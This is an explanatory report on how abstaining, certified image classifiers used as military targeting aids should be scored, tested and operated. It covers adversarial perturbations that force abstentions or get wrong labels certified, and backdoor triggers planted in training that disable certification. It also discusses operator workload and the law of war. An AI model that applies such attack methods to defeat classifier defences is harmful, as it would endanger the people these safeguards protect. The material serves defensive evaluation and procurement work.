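Chen and colleagues object that rejection causes problems in many applications. If a self-driving car rejects a slightly altered speed-limit sign, it may be unable to choose an action, and a person may have to intervene. They also show that the lenient rule can produce very misleading scores. One earlier method, CCAT, rejected only 1.82% of clean images of handwritten digits and achieved a robust accuracy of 75.5% when rejecting an altered image did not count as an error. But for 99.3% of the test images, an attack could make CCAT reject the image without changing any pixel by more than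 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 5 brightness levels.

They make the penalty for a rejection depend on the size of the alteration. Rejecting a clean image carries the same penalty as an error, and the penalty falls or stays level as the alteration grows. A step loss applies the full penalty up to a chosen size and none beyond it. A ramp loss lowers the penalty gradually, following (1 − r/ε)ᵗ, where r is the size of the alteration, ε is the largest one the test allows and t sets how quickly the penalty falls. At t = 2, rejecting an image altered by half the maximum carries a quarter of the penalty for an error. For each image, the score uses the worst result an attacker can cause, whether a wrong label or a penalized rejection.

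On the digits with ε = 0.3, CCAT's average loss was 0.168 when rejecting altered images added nothing to the loss. It rose to 0.926 when rejections counted as full errors for alterations up to 5% of the maximum, and to 1.000 at 10%, where the attacks succeeded on every test image. Chen and colleagues' own method, which rejects an image if a small further change would alter its label, had a loss of about 0.04 in all three cases.

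The choice of loss can still change the ranking. With the 10% step loss, their method combined with standard adversarial training had a loss of 0.040, against 0.061 for the best rival. With the ramp loss at t = 2, it had a loss of 0.133, against 0.075 for the same rival. The order changes because their method tends to reject heavily altered images, and the ramp loss still penalizes many of those rejections. These losses come from attacks the researchers ran, so a stronger attack could raise them.

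The argument behind the method also helps a buyer decide how much rejection to allow. Suppose every clean image is at least three-quarters of ε from the boundary where the label changes, and the classifier rejects anything within a quarter of ε of that boundary. An alteration of up to half of ε can't bring the image into the rejection zone, so the classifier still answers correctly. A larger alteration, up to ε, can move the image at most a quarter of ε past the boundary, which is still inside the zone, so the classifier rejects it instead of returning a wrong label. Widening the zone would catch stronger attacks but would also let weaker ones force a rejection.

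Because the buyer may not know the right loss in advance, Chen and colleagues recommend reporting a curve. For each perturbation size, the curve shows the share of images on which an attacker can cause either a wrong label with a perturbation within ε or a rejection with a perturbation no larger than that size. The buyer can then use the curve to calculate the loss for any step or ramp. A contract could require the curve and set a pass mark at one size.

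For a targeting aid, the harm from an abstention also depends on what the attacker wants. If an enemy alters the appearance of its own tank to hide it, an abstention may serve the enemy almost as well as the label "truck". If the enemy wants the aid to label an ambulance as a tank, an abstention defeats the attack. Testers can treat these cases differently because they made the alterations and know their purpose. They should therefore record right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately for each kind of attack, and keep those results apart from the ones for clean images.

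### Attack tests that forbid abstention

*Robust Privacy* counts abstentions when it reports certified radii, to avoid overstating the guarantee, but forbids them when it measures resistance to attacks. In its certification experiment, a classifier predicted whether people in medical insurance records were high-risk. At the highest noise level, with 1,000 noisy copies of each record, the classifier abstained on 8.1% of records and its accuracy was 82.0%. With 5,000 copies, it abstained on 3.6% and its accuracy was 84.2%.

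The paper concludes that more copies improve both accuracy and privacy. If those accuracy figures count abstentions as errors, excluding abstentions would change them to about 89.2% and 87.4%. The smaller sample would then look more accurate, as it does on ImageNet.

In another experiment, an attacker repeatedly queried a face-recognition model to reconstruct the faces of people in its training data. With 100 copies and σ = 0.05, the attack's success rate fell from 73% to 21%, while the model kept 98.4% accuracy. The classifier had to return a label every time, so none of the fall came from refusals.

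A buyer can use the same approach to find out why an attack on a targeting aid failed. The tester runs the attack once with abstention turned off and once on the product as delivered. If the attack succeeds only with abstention turned off, the product's resistance comes from abstaining. That may be acceptable, but the buyer should know it before paying for "robustness". The run without abstention can't replace the other run, because nobody will use that version of the product. The attacker should be free to choose a different strategy for each version.

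### How test software records an abstention

Even with a careful scoring rule, software can miscount abstentions as predictions. Many programs represent an answer as a row of numbers, one for each class, and choose the class with the largest number. A row of zeros is a natural way to record an abstention. But argmax, the usual command for finding the largest number, returns the first position when all the numbers are equal, so a scoring script would count the abstention as a vote for the first class. Recording abstentions as −1 carries a similar risk. In Python, position −1 means the last item in a list, so a script that looks up the name of the class would return the last one.

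This mistake is easy to miss on a public benchmark. ImageNet has 1,000 equally common classes, so counting abstentions on 12% of the images as the first class would add only about 0.01 percentage points to accuracy. In a military test set, the first class might be "no target" and account for 60% of the images. If the abstentions fall evenly across the classes, the same mistake would add about 7 points. Coverage would also appear to be 100%, so a product could pass any coverage floor. In service, an operator would see "no target" where the classifier had abstained.

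Testers may well use the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source library of attacks and defences that includes randomized smoothing. Before calculating any scores, they should check how the installed version encodes an abstention and whether its prediction and certification functions encode it the same way.

A tester can check how any software counts abstentions by replacing the base classifier with a dummy that labels each noisy copy "truck" or "tank" at random, with equal probability. At α = 0.001, PREDICT should abstain at least 99.9% of the time, and the scoring script should report coverage close to zero. If it reports high coverage, it is counting abstentions as answers. The safest format for a contract to require has a separate field for whether the classifier answered, with the label left blank if it did not.

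## How an adversary can force abstentions

An adversary who can't make a smoothed classifier return a wrong label may still be able to stop it from returning any label, as Cohen and colleagues point out. Their certificate covers the smoothed classifier, which votes over every possible noisy copy of a picture. A product in the field may vote with only 100 copies, and PREDICT abstains unless one label leads by a clear margin. An adversary who moves a picture almost to the edge of its certified radius can leave the right label with just over half the vote. The right label still leads, so the certificate holds, but PREDICT will abstain nearly every time.

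Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022) say in *Randomized Smoothing under Attack* that the certified classifier "does not exist in practice". The practical classifier behaves like the certified one only as the number of noisy copies of the input goes to infinity.

### The answer radius

A buyer who wants to know how large a perturbation the product can withstand and still answer therefore needs the answer radius, not the certified radius. The answer radius is the perturbation size below which PREDICT answers at a stated rate, here 99%.

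Suppose the top label has a share p of the vote on the clean picture. After a perturbation of length d, its share may fall to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ),

but no lower. Cohen and colleagues derive this limit on the way to their radius formula. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, prove it differently. They convert the vote share into standard deviations with Φ⁻¹ and show that moving the picture by a distance σ changes the result by at most 1, whatever the base classifier.

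Now let q be the share that the top label needs for PREDICT to answer 99% of the time. The answer radius is the distance at which the worst-case share has fallen to q:

answer radius = σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)) = R − σΦ⁻¹(q).

With 100 copies and α = 0.001, PREDICT needs 67 votes for the top label if only two labels receive votes. A true share of 67% would produce that many only about half the time, so q has to be higher, at about 76.7%. Since Φ⁻¹(0.767) is about 0.73, the answer radius for p = 0.99 and σ = 0.25 is 0.25 × (2.33 − 0.73), or 0.40, while the certified radius is 0.58.

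| Copies (n) | Votes needed | True share for a 99% answer rate (q) | Answer radius | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 67% | 76.7% | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| 1,000 | 55.3% | 58.9% | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| 10,000 | 51.7% | 52.8% | 0.56 | 0.58 |

The gap between the two radii doesn't depend on p, so it is the same for every picture. At σ = 0.25 it is 0.18 with 100 copies, 0.06 with 1,000 and 0.02 with 10,000. It is roughly 7σ/√n, so halving it takes four times as many copies. A tester who has already run CERTIFY can find each picture's answer radius by subtracting the gap from its certified radius, without running the model again. The answer radius has the same failure probability α as the certificate. With 100 copies at σ = 0.25, a picture with a certified radius below 0.18 has no answer radius, because PREDICT might abstain on it more than 1% of the time even if nobody has altered it.

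The next table shows how quickly the abstention rate can rise outside the answer radius. It gives the highest rate that an adversary could force on the picture with p = 0.99.

| Perturbation | Top label's share | 100 copies | 1,000 copies | 10,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 77% | 1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.45 | 70% | 22% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.50 | 63% | 78% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
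| 0.55 | 55% | 99% | 56% | under 0.1% |
| 0.58 | 50% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

A smaller failure probability makes it easier for an adversary to force an abstention. At α = 10⁻⁶, PREDICT needs 75 votes out of 100 to answer, and the answer radius drops from 0.40 to 0.34.

### Products that demand a certificate in service

Some products may run CERTIFY on each picture and abstain unless the certified radius reaches a required size. An adversary can disrupt these with a much smaller perturbation. Salman and colleagues prove that moving a picture by d can reduce its certified radius by up to d. If the product requires a radius of 0.5 and the clean picture has 0.58, a perturbation of 0.08 can be enough to remove the certificate. Because of sampling error, the product is guaranteed to answer 99% of the time only for perturbations up to about 0.07, even with 100,000 noisy copies.

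To change the label on the same picture, an adversary would need a perturbation at least seven times as long as the one that forces an abstention. A buyer who requires a certificate for every answer therefore makes it much easier for an adversary to stop the product from answering. The buyer can offset some of this by requiring a smaller radius in service than in the acceptance test. With a required radius of 0.25, the adversary needs a perturbation of about 0.33 to force an abstention.

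### How pessimistic the worst case is

All these figures assume the least favourable base classifier consistent with the vote. Cohen and colleagues show that for a two-class linear classifier, which splits the inputs with a flat boundary, the certified radius is exactly the distance to that boundary. The forced abstention rates in the table are therefore also exact for such a classifier.

For other classifiers, the formula can be far too pessimistic. Cohen and colleagues built a classifier to have a near-zero certified radius but give the same answer everywhere. Any perturbation makes its vote more decisive, so PREDICT is most likely to abstain on the clean input.

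Real networks fall in between, and where they fall seems to depend on what the attacker knows. Maho and colleagues ran three attacks that used only the classifier's output label on 200 ImageNet pictures, with up to 2,000 queries per picture. The perturbations that changed the label were at least 30 times as large as the certified radii. This suggests that, in the directions those attacks found, vote shares fall much more slowly than in the worst case. However, an adversary can force an abstention before the label changes, so the perturbations needed for abstentions would be a smaller multiple of the certified radii.

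Attackers with full access to the model do better. Salman and colleagues argue that the attack Cohen and colleagues ran on certified pictures should have tried to lower the correct label's share of the vote, instead of looking for a picture that would fool the base classifier despite the noise. Their own attack tries to lower that share, and on CIFAR-10 it brought accuracy under attack noticeably closer to certified accuracy. A buyer who thinks an enemy might capture or steal a copy of the product should probably plan around the worst-case figures.

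### What forced abstentions cost

Abstaining shifts work to the fallback, which may be a second model, a person or no action at all. Lorenz and colleagues describe the effect with two formulas, in which a is the abstention rate. If the fallback gives worse answers than the model, the average utility of the system is

u_total = (1 − a)u_model + a·u_fallback.

If the model's answers are right 90% of the time and the fallback's 60%, raising the abstention rate from 12% to 78% lowers the system's accuracy from 86% to 67%.

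This formula treats every abstention as equally harmful, which probably understates the damage from an attack. On clean ImageNet pictures, most abstentions with 100 copies replaced wrong answers, so they did little harm. An adversary can instead choose pictures that the model nearly always gets right, such as one where the correct answer gets 99% of the vote.

Other fallbacks keep the quality of the answers but use more resources. The average cost is then

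c_total = c_model + a·c_fallback,

because the system always runs the model first. One such fallback is the two-stage run described earlier, which spends another 15 seconds taking 10,000 copies whenever 100 are not enough. A forced abstention rate of 78% would raise its average time from about 2 seconds per picture to about 12.

A product that receives ten pictures a minute has 6 seconds for each, so it can keep up only while the abstention rate stays below 39%. Above that, a queue grows for as long as the attack lasts, which delays unaltered pictures too. The extra copies still defeat an attack on any single picture at a perturbation of 0.5, but the adversary can use the queue to make the aid unavailable. Lorenz and colleagues describe the same danger for an app store that sends uncertified programs to human reviewers, because a sudden flood of such programs could overwhelm them.

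### Attacks that disable certification

Lorenz and colleagues also tested whether an attacker who tampers with a model's training can later make certification fail on demand. They planted a hidden trigger, a mark that the attacker can add to a picture once the model is in service. All their experiments used deterministic certifiers rather than randomized smoothing.

In the most striking case, on handwritten digits, the share of predictions with a certificate fell from 94.8% to zero when the trigger was present. The attack left accuracy intact, with 98.6% of those pictures still labelled correctly. On pictures without the trigger, accuracy was unchanged and the certified share fell by about one point, so an acceptance test on clean pictures would not have revealed the attack.

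The paper's abstract attributes a drop of up to 95 percentage points to adding 1% poisoned data to the training set, but in its detailed results, that drop came from an attacker who controlled the whole training process. With 1% poisoned data, the largest drop the paper reports is about 85 points, from 88.3% to 3.5%. Its main table gives 15.6% instead of 3.5% for what appears to be the same experiment, though a drop to either level would still disable the product.

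The effect was smaller on harder tasks. For traffic signs, poisoning 1% of the data reduced the certified share from 83% to 41% in a model trained for certification. In a larger network, the certified share was 20% on clean pictures and 10% with the trigger.

Three existing defences against hidden triggers did little. One removes parts of the network that clean pictures rarely activate. It raised the share of triggered pictures that were certified from 15.6% to at most 38%, compared with about 91% for clean pictures. The other two check for signs of a trigger and found none.

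Lorenz and colleagues think similar attacks would probably work on randomized smoothing, but they did not test this. A trigger would have to remain effective under heavy noise, which may rule out faint marks. A large or high-contrast trigger could easily survive, and the certified radius gives no protection against a change that big. Until someone tests this, a buyer has no good reason to assume smoothing is immune, and should ask where the supplier's training data and pretrained models came from.

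### The missing measurement

No published study appears to report how often an attacker can force a smoothed classifier to abstain. Most attack experiments use a setup that can't measure this rate. Maho and colleagues took a majority vote, so their classifier always gave an answer, and *Robust Privacy* also ruled out abstention in its attack tests.

*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) reports that accuracy under attack stops improving at about five noisy copies. With five copies, PREDICT would always abstain at α = 0.001, so these experiments must have used a much looser abstention test or none at all.

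Salman and colleagues come closest to measuring abstention under attack. They ran PREDICT on attacked CIFAR-10 pictures with different numbers of copies and found that accuracy rose with the number of copies, which they attribute to fewer abstentions. This is direct evidence that PREDICT abstains more often on attacked pictures when it uses fewer copies. But they counted abstentions and wrong labels together as failures and reported only a graph of accuracy, so readers cannot work out the abstention rate.

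The reported abstention rates for CERTIFY on clean pictures were lower for models trained on attacked pictures than for models trained with the method of Cohen and colleagues. For the models that scored best at a radius of 0.5, the rates were 3.3% and 15.2%, respectively. At a radius of 2.0, they were 13.2% and 29.5%. These figures suggest that better training would also make forced abstention harder, since an attacker would have to change more votes when the clean vote is more decisive.

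The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run. Inside the certified radius, the attack that most lowers the correct label's share is also the best one for causing an abstention, so testers can use existing attacks unchanged and only need to record abstentions separately.

### More copies

Taking more copies is the obvious remedy, and the first increase helps most. Going from 100 to 1,000 copies raises the answer radius in the example from 0.40 to 0.53, and going to 10,000 adds only another 0.03. If time grows in proportion to the number of copies, each picture takes about 1.5 seconds with 1,000 copies and 15 seconds with 10,000.

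The product should count the extra copies in one large vote. At a perturbation of 0.5, ten separate votes of 100 copies would produce at least one answer about 92% of the time, while a single vote of 1,000 would produce an answer almost every time. Ten separate votes also create ten chances for a sampling error.

Maho and colleagues found that classifiers resisted all three of their attacks better when they voted over fewer noisy copies of the input, which is an argument against a large sample. Those attacks search for the exact place where the label changes, and a small vote gives inconsistent answers near it. This matters most where the attacker can query the classifier many times. An enemy facing a targeting aid usually can't do that without first obtaining a copy of the system.

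The second, more serious, is that outside the certified radius, more copies can turn an abstention into a wrong answer. In the worst case, a perturbation of 0.65 to the same picture gives the wrong label about 61% of the vote. With 100 copies, PREDICT then abstains 88% of the time and returns the wrong label 12% of the time. With 1,000 copies, it returns the wrong label almost every time. A buyer who fears wrong labels much more than abstentions might therefore prefer the smaller sample, or use 1,000 copies and require a wider margin than PREDICT's test does.

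### A stated answer radius

Lorenz and colleagues say that a worst-case guarantee on how often an attacker can force a system to abstain would substantially limit such attacks. The answer radius provides such a guarantee for small perturbations. Cohen and colleagues suggested something similar, noting that a variant of their theorem could require the top label to lead by a margin.

Stating the answer radius would change what the buyer thinks the product can do. The ImageNet model that Cohen and colleagues certified for 49% of pictures at a radius of 0.5 has an answer radius on those pictures of at least 0.32 if it uses 100 noisy copies in service, and at least 0.44 if it uses 1,000. A buyer who wants reliable answers at 0.5 needs a certified radius of 0.68 with 100 copies or 0.56 with 1,000, and fewer pictures will reach either.

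The answer radius, like the certified radius, does not protect against an enemy who tries to force an abstention with smoke, netting or a sticker on the vehicle.

### An abstention limit tested under attack

The contract can also limit the abstention rate on attacked pictures. Suppose the limit is 10% at a perturbation of 0.3. The tester attacks 500 random pictures, runs PREDICT once on each with as many copies as the product uses in service, and counts the abstentions. For 95% confidence that the true abstention rate is below 10%, the product can abstain on at most 38 of the 500 pictures.

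The result depends on the strength of the attack. Salman and colleagues' attack did worse than an ordinary attack on the base classifier when it used one noisy copy to choose each step, but it improved with more copies, up to about 128. A supplier who ran the weak version would report too few forced abstentions, so the buyer should choose the attack. An attack with 20 steps of 128 copies each processes 2,560 copies per picture, far fewer than the 100,000 needed for a certificate.

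A test like this can't prove that a better attack would fail. The answer radius covers every attack of the stated size, but it may be too pessimistic. For the ImageNet model with 100 copies, the answer radius guarantees right answers on about 49% of the test pictures at a perturbation of 0.32, and PREDICT got 65% right on clean pictures. Accuracy under the best possible attack of that size should lie between those figures, and testing with a strong attack lowers the upper end of the range.

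Larger physical changes and hidden triggers have no such guarantee, so testing is the only evidence. The tester can photograph vehicles with nets, stickers or partial smoke cover and apply a separate limit to those pictures. A hidden trigger will escape this test unless the tester happens to reproduce it. Lorenz and colleagues therefore conclude that the fallback must be able to handle the system's full load, and that a buyer who sizes it for the 12% of abstentions seen on clean pictures would be unprepared for an attack.

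## What operators do when a targeting aid abstains

When PREDICT abstains, the operator learns only that no label had a clear enough lead in the vote. The object could be a tank, a bus or a shadow, and the sensor could be working normally.

An abstention is also weak evidence of tampering. Suppose an adversary has altered one picture in 100, and the aid abstains on 78% of the altered pictures and 12% of the others. (The 78% is the worst case from the earlier example, with 100 copies and a perturbation of 0.5.) Then only about 6% of the abstentions involve an altered picture.

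A sudden rise in abstentions is more informative than a single one. An aid that processes 600 unrelated pictures an hour and normally abstains on 12% will abstain about 72 times, and chance alone will almost never push the count above 100. If the count reaches 120, something has changed, though the cause could be fog, a dirty lens or unfamiliar terrain as easily as an attack. Someone has to be watching the count to notice, and that can't be assumed. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, the US Congress's watchdog, of officials on ten military AI projects. Officials on three of the projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment.

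The operator also has to be able to see each abstention. If the aid draws boxes only around objects it has labelled, an abstention looks the same as empty ground.

### Certified answers on altered pictures

An operator can't assume that a certified answer came from a clean picture, because a large enough alteration can get the wrong label certified. A capable attacker will aim for this. In *Et Tu Certifications*, Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested such an attack on smoothed classifiers. They counted it as successful only if the altered picture was itself certified, because a radius of zero would probably prompt an inspection. In the worst case for the worked example, a perturbation of 0.58 produces a tie and an abstention, but one of 1.16 gives the wrong label a radius of 0.58, the same as the right label had on the clean picture. The second picture looks more trustworthy to an operator,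 although the adversary has altered it twice as much.

Altered pictures may tend to have smaller certified radii, because attackers usually stop close to the decision boundary, but Cullen and colleagues call this a heuristic with no theory behind it. They argue that an operator can reliably act only on the absence of a certificate. A missing certificate is therefore a reason for the operator of a targeting aid to look again, but having one doesn't justify skipping any of the usual checks.

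They also recommend giving only trusted users access to certificates, since attackers can use the radii to find smaller perturbations. An operator seldom needs the exact radius, so the product could keep it in a protected log and show only whether it met the required minimum.

### Comparing the fallbacks

The easiest fallback is to draw more noisy copies of the same picture. On ImageNet, increasing the number of copies from 100 to 10,000 produced more answers, but only about 36% of those added answers were right, compared with 74% of the answers given at 100 copies. The product should therefore mark answers that needed a second run.

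Extra copies can also hide the ambiguity of a picture, such as the one of the truck parked half behind a tank. With 100,000 copies, PREDICT would answer "truck" on a vote of 51% to 49% instead of abstaining.

A second look, from another angle or a minute later, adds information. If abstentions on the two looks were independent, the abstention rate would fall from 12% to 1.4%, but they probably aren't, because whatever hid the vehicle the first time may still be hiding it. If the aid abstains again on 60% of second looks, about 7% of the objects remain without an answer. A second look can also defeat an attacker who tampered with one image file, but a net or sticker on the vehicle will still be there. The operator needs a limit on the number of looks, because an aid given enough of them will eventually label almost anything.

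A second sensor helps when a classifier abstains because of the first sensor's limitations. Two decades ago, the US Air Force's Scientific Advisory Board concluded that no single sensor could reliably detect every class of target through camouflage and clutter (Dougherty, 2005, *Automatic Target Recognition*). Radar works through cloud, and an infrared camera can show a warm engine under a net. But if the camera's classifier abstains and the radar's classifier outputs "tank", the operator has only one classification, so software that combines sensors should not count the abstention as partial agreement.

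A person can use evidence that the classifier never receives, such as the direction of the road, radio reports or the time of day. Dougherty's panel described target recognition as an aid to human judgment, not a substitute for it. Human judgment fails too, especially under strain. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, gives a first-hand account of mistaken identification by a US Ranger platoon twenty hours into a firefight in Afghanistan. The analyst who reviews abstentions also gets unusually difficult pictures, so a buyer shouldn't predict the analyst's accuracy from a test on ordinary ones.

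Holding fire requires no equipment and is nearly always possible. Its cost depends entirely on what the object turns out to be.

These fallbacks can run at the same time. The product can draw 10,000 copies in about 15 seconds while an analyst looks at the picture. However, based on experiments with people, the analyst should form a view before the second vote appears.

### How much work abstentions create

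Suppose the aid processes 600 pictures an hour and an analyst takes an average of one minute to review each abstention. The table shows the resulting workload and how long a picture waits before review begins.

| Abstention rate | Review work per hour | Analysts | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6 minutes | 1 | 7 seconds |
| 4% | 24 minutes | 1 | 40 seconds |
| 12% | 72 minutes | 2 | 34 seconds |
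| 50% | 300 minutes | 6 | 35 seconds |

The waits come from a standard queueing formula, which assumes that abstentions arrive at random and that many reviews are short and a few are long. At a 12% abstention rate, a single analyst would fall behind by 12 pictures an hour and finish an eight-hour shift with a backlog of 96. At 50%, the reviews would fully occupy five analysts, leaving them no time to catch up after a busy spell, so the queue would keep growing. A sixth analyst would bring the wait down to about half a minute. If the hard pictures take two minutes each, all the workloads double.

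The first three rates come from the ImageNet model with 10,000, 1,000 and 100 copies per picture, so a buyer can use more computing and fewer analysts. One graphics card can easily keep up with 1,000 copies per picture, but 10,000 would need three cards.

The lighter workload comes with more wrong answers. The ImageNet model would give about 138 wrong answers an hour with 100 copies and about 180 with 10,000. Analysts who look only at abstentions will catch none of these errors, so the buyer needs a separate check on the pictures that receive an answer.

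Dougherty's panel considered automatic recognition essential because sensors were collecting more imagery than analysts could examine. Each time a targeting aid abstains, the image goes back to those analysts.

### How people respond to an uncertain aid

The US Army has tested soldiers with an aid that displays its uncertainty, which is related to abstention but not the same. Gardony, Whitig and Okano (2024), in *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*, recruited 36 active-duty soldiers and analysed data from 29. In virtual reality, a figure walked towards the participant from 50 or 75 metres away, wearing friendly camouflage, enemy camouflage or a blend of the two. The participant had to decide from the camouflage whether the figure was a friend or an enemy, while watching nearby windows for a civilian.

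Each soldier worked under three conditions. In one, a plain box surrounded the figure. In the other two, the box also showed an estimate of how likely the figure was to be an enemy, either as a partly filled bar or as a row of ten dots. Software simulated the estimate, updating it ten times a second and making it more accurate as the figure approached.

The researchers expected the estimates to improve accuracy, but found little evidence of an overall effect. The soldiers' caution about answering "enemy" did seem to change. The table shows how often each answer was wrong when the camouflage was a pure pattern and the figure started at 75 metres.

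| Display | "Enemy" answers that were wrong | "Friendly" answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plain box | 18% | 38% |
| Box and bar | 39% | 39% |
| Box and dots | 33% | 37% |

With the plain box, soldiers apparently said "enemy" only when they were fairly sure. Gardony and colleagues attribute this caution to training on avoiding friendly fire. When either estimate was on the screen, the share of "enemy" answers that were wrong roughly doubled. For figures that started at 50 metres, the soldiers stayed cautious under all three conditions. The researchers conclude that soldiers trusted the aid more when they couldn't see well themselves. In this simulation, the estimate was also least accurate at those times.

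The doubling is less certain than it looks. The paper's 95% interval for the 39% of wrong "enemy" answers is 1% to 22%, which can't be right because it excludes the estimate. The interval for the dots, 20% to 47%, overlaps the one for the plain box, 6% to 34%. The researchers compared "enemy" with "friendly" answers under each display but did not test the displays directly against each other.

An aid that abstained on distant figures would leave the soldier with something like the plain box, so the experiment gives some reason to prefer abstention to an uncertain number. The evidence is inconclusive, because the soldiers with the plain box had no reason to think that an aid had tried and failed to identify the figure. Knowing that an aid had failed might make soldiers more careful or make them guess. No published experiment appears to have tested soldiers with an aid that abstains.

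In a civilian study, *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2022), Bondi, Koster and colleagues asked people to classify wildlife-conservation images, including some that an AI system had handed over to them because it was unsure. Telling people that the system had handed over an image, without revealing its tentative label, significantly improved their accuracy. The task had none of the time pressure or danger of combat, but the result, like the Army's, indicates that a weak suggestion can do harm.

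*An informative confidence metric for ATR*, from Sandia National Laboratories, takes the opposing view that every target identification should reach the analyst with an estimate of its reliability, so that the analyst knows how much to trust the software. That is sensible when the aid gives an answer. When it abstains, the equivalent would be a display of the votes, such as "truck 60, tank 40", which a hurried operator could easily misread as a 60% chance of a truck. A reasonable compromise is to show the votes only after the analyst has recorded a judgment.

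Speed also matters. Soldiers in the Army experiment answered in 3.3 seconds on average, and a run of 10,000 copies would have finished long after they had decided. (The average was 15.7 seconds in an earlier version without points and other game-like incentives, so the pace depends heavily on the setting.)

### "No answer", "unknown" and "hostile"

Air-defence and naval crews have long had categories for contacts they can't identify. Under US and NATO display standards, a contact is "pending" until someone evaluates it and "unknown" if the evaluation doesn't identify it. Both categories are separate from "suspect" and "hostile".

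An abstention by one classifier fits "pending" better than "unknown", because the other sensors and the operator have yet to contribute. If they can't identify the contact either, it becomes "unknown", and the crew keeps tracking it. Conversely, an answer from the aid doesn't mean it has recognised the object. Gardony and colleagues note that current target classifiers perform poorly on objects outside their training data. A smoothed classifier can vote almost unanimously for "truck" when shown a kind of bus absent from that data.

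In July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The crew had taken the airliner for an Iranian fighter, partly because it had not answered the ship's radio warnings. The US military investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the aircraft had been climbing, although crew members had reported that it was descending. Either a hostile pilot or an airline pilot listening to a different frequency might leave a warning unanswered.

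An abstention should carry even less weight than an aircraft's failure to answer a call, because it comes from the operator's own software. Suppose one vehicle in ten is hostile, and the aid abstains on 24% of hostile vehicles but only 12% of others because hostile crews use camouflage. An abstention then raises the chance that a vehicle is hostile from 10% to about 18%. That is a good reason to keep watching the vehicle, but more than four out of five vehicles that trigger an abstention are still not hostile.

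### What the law requires in cases of doubt

The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions has two rules on doubt. Under Article 50(1), a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. Under Article 52(3), an attacker who doubts whether a house, school, place of worship or other normally civilian object is making an effective contribution to military action must presume that it isn't. Article 57 also requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not.

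States disagree about how much doubt triggers these rules. When the United Kingdom ratified the protocol, it declared that Article 50(1) applies only if substantial doubt remains after an assessment of the available information, and that the article does not override a commander's duty to protect the troops. Trucks are also a hard case for Article 52(3) because both armies and civilians use them, but Article 50(1) still protects the people inside.

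The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual used to say that customary law contained no such presumption. Since a revision in July 2023, it has told commanders to presume that people and objects are protected from attack unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives.

An abstention cannot overturn that presumption, because it contains no information that the object is military. It doesn't forbid an attack either, because the doubt that matters in law is that of the person deciding on the attack, who may have watched the vehicle fire a missile a moment earlier. By the same reasoning, a certified answer of "truck" doesn't remove legal doubt, because the label doesn't show who is driving or what the truck is carrying.

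A US attack in Iran in February 2026 shows what is at stake under Article 52(3). According to Hindustan Times' *U.S. Was Unprepared for Drone Warfare, Pentagon's Emil Michael Says*, it hit a girls' school that the US had mistaken for a military target and killed more than 100 people, including dozens of children. The planning had involved an AI targeting system. The US has not released its findings, so the public can't tell whether the system identified the school wrongly, abstained or had nothing to do with the identification.

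### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, calls for testing and training that provide sufficient confidence in how an autonomous weapon will behave. One requirement is that the weapon completes engagements within a timeframe, an area and other relevant constraints that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get more input from the operator before continuing.

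The stop-or-ask clause belongs to the requirement about time, area and other constraints. The separate requirement that weapons function as anticipated against adversaries who take countermeasures has no such clause, so a weapon that performs badly does not always have to stop or ask. An abstention clearly triggers the duty only if the constraints require a positive identification. For example, if the commander's instruction is to strike only vehicles that the classifier has identified as tanks, an abstaining weapon has to stop or ask.

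The first version, from 2012, required measures to "ensure" the listed behaviour. Scharre (2023) points out the change and considers the new wording, "provide sufficient confidence", a softer requirement. Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that the new text drops the word "human" before "operator" in its definition of an autonomous weapon, but still defines an operator as a person. A second classifier therefore can't supply the operator input that the clause requires.

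The directive does not apply to unarmed platforms or to autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. It probably does not cover a classifier on an image analyst's computer, though it does cover the same classifier inside a munition that selects targets. For covered weapons, the interface must give transparent feedback on the system's status and be readily understandable, for example by showing which actions the operator needs to take. An interface that leaves the label blank when the classifier abstains would probably not meet that requirement.

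Busy operators may want to shorten their queue by lowering the margin at which the aid abstains. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), a system must be tested again if its operating state changes, for example through machine learning. A new abstention threshold could plausibly count as such a change, since it alters which targets receive a label.

The 2023 text is probably still in force, though not for long. The Congressional Research Service quoted the stop-or-ask clause as policy in March 2026. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. The deadline was 3 September, but officials were still revising the directive late that month, according to Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, which cites a Washington Post story. No replacement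 appears to have come out by the end of November.

A buyer who wants a human to review every abstention can't rely on a dedicated treaty to require it. UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, citing the Washington Post, reports that the two countries had draft UN rules stripped of a requirement that a person verify a target selected by AI before a strike. In November, a review conference in Geneva agreed only to continue work for another two years, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). The existing law of war still applies to AI weapons.

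### Caution, delay and missed threats

Sending abstentions to a person takes time, and the target may move in the meantime. A vehicle travelling at 50 km/h covers about 210 metres in the 15 seconds spent running extra noisy copies of the input, and more than 800 metres during a one-minute review. By then it may have reached cover, a crowded street or friendly troops.

At 600 pictures an hour and the rates in the camouflage example, the aid would abstain on about 79 pictures an hour, about 14 of which would show hostile vehicles. An operator who holds fire and moves on each time would lose all 14. Continuing to track the vehicles while holding fire would avoid much of that loss, provided that a sensor is free to do it.

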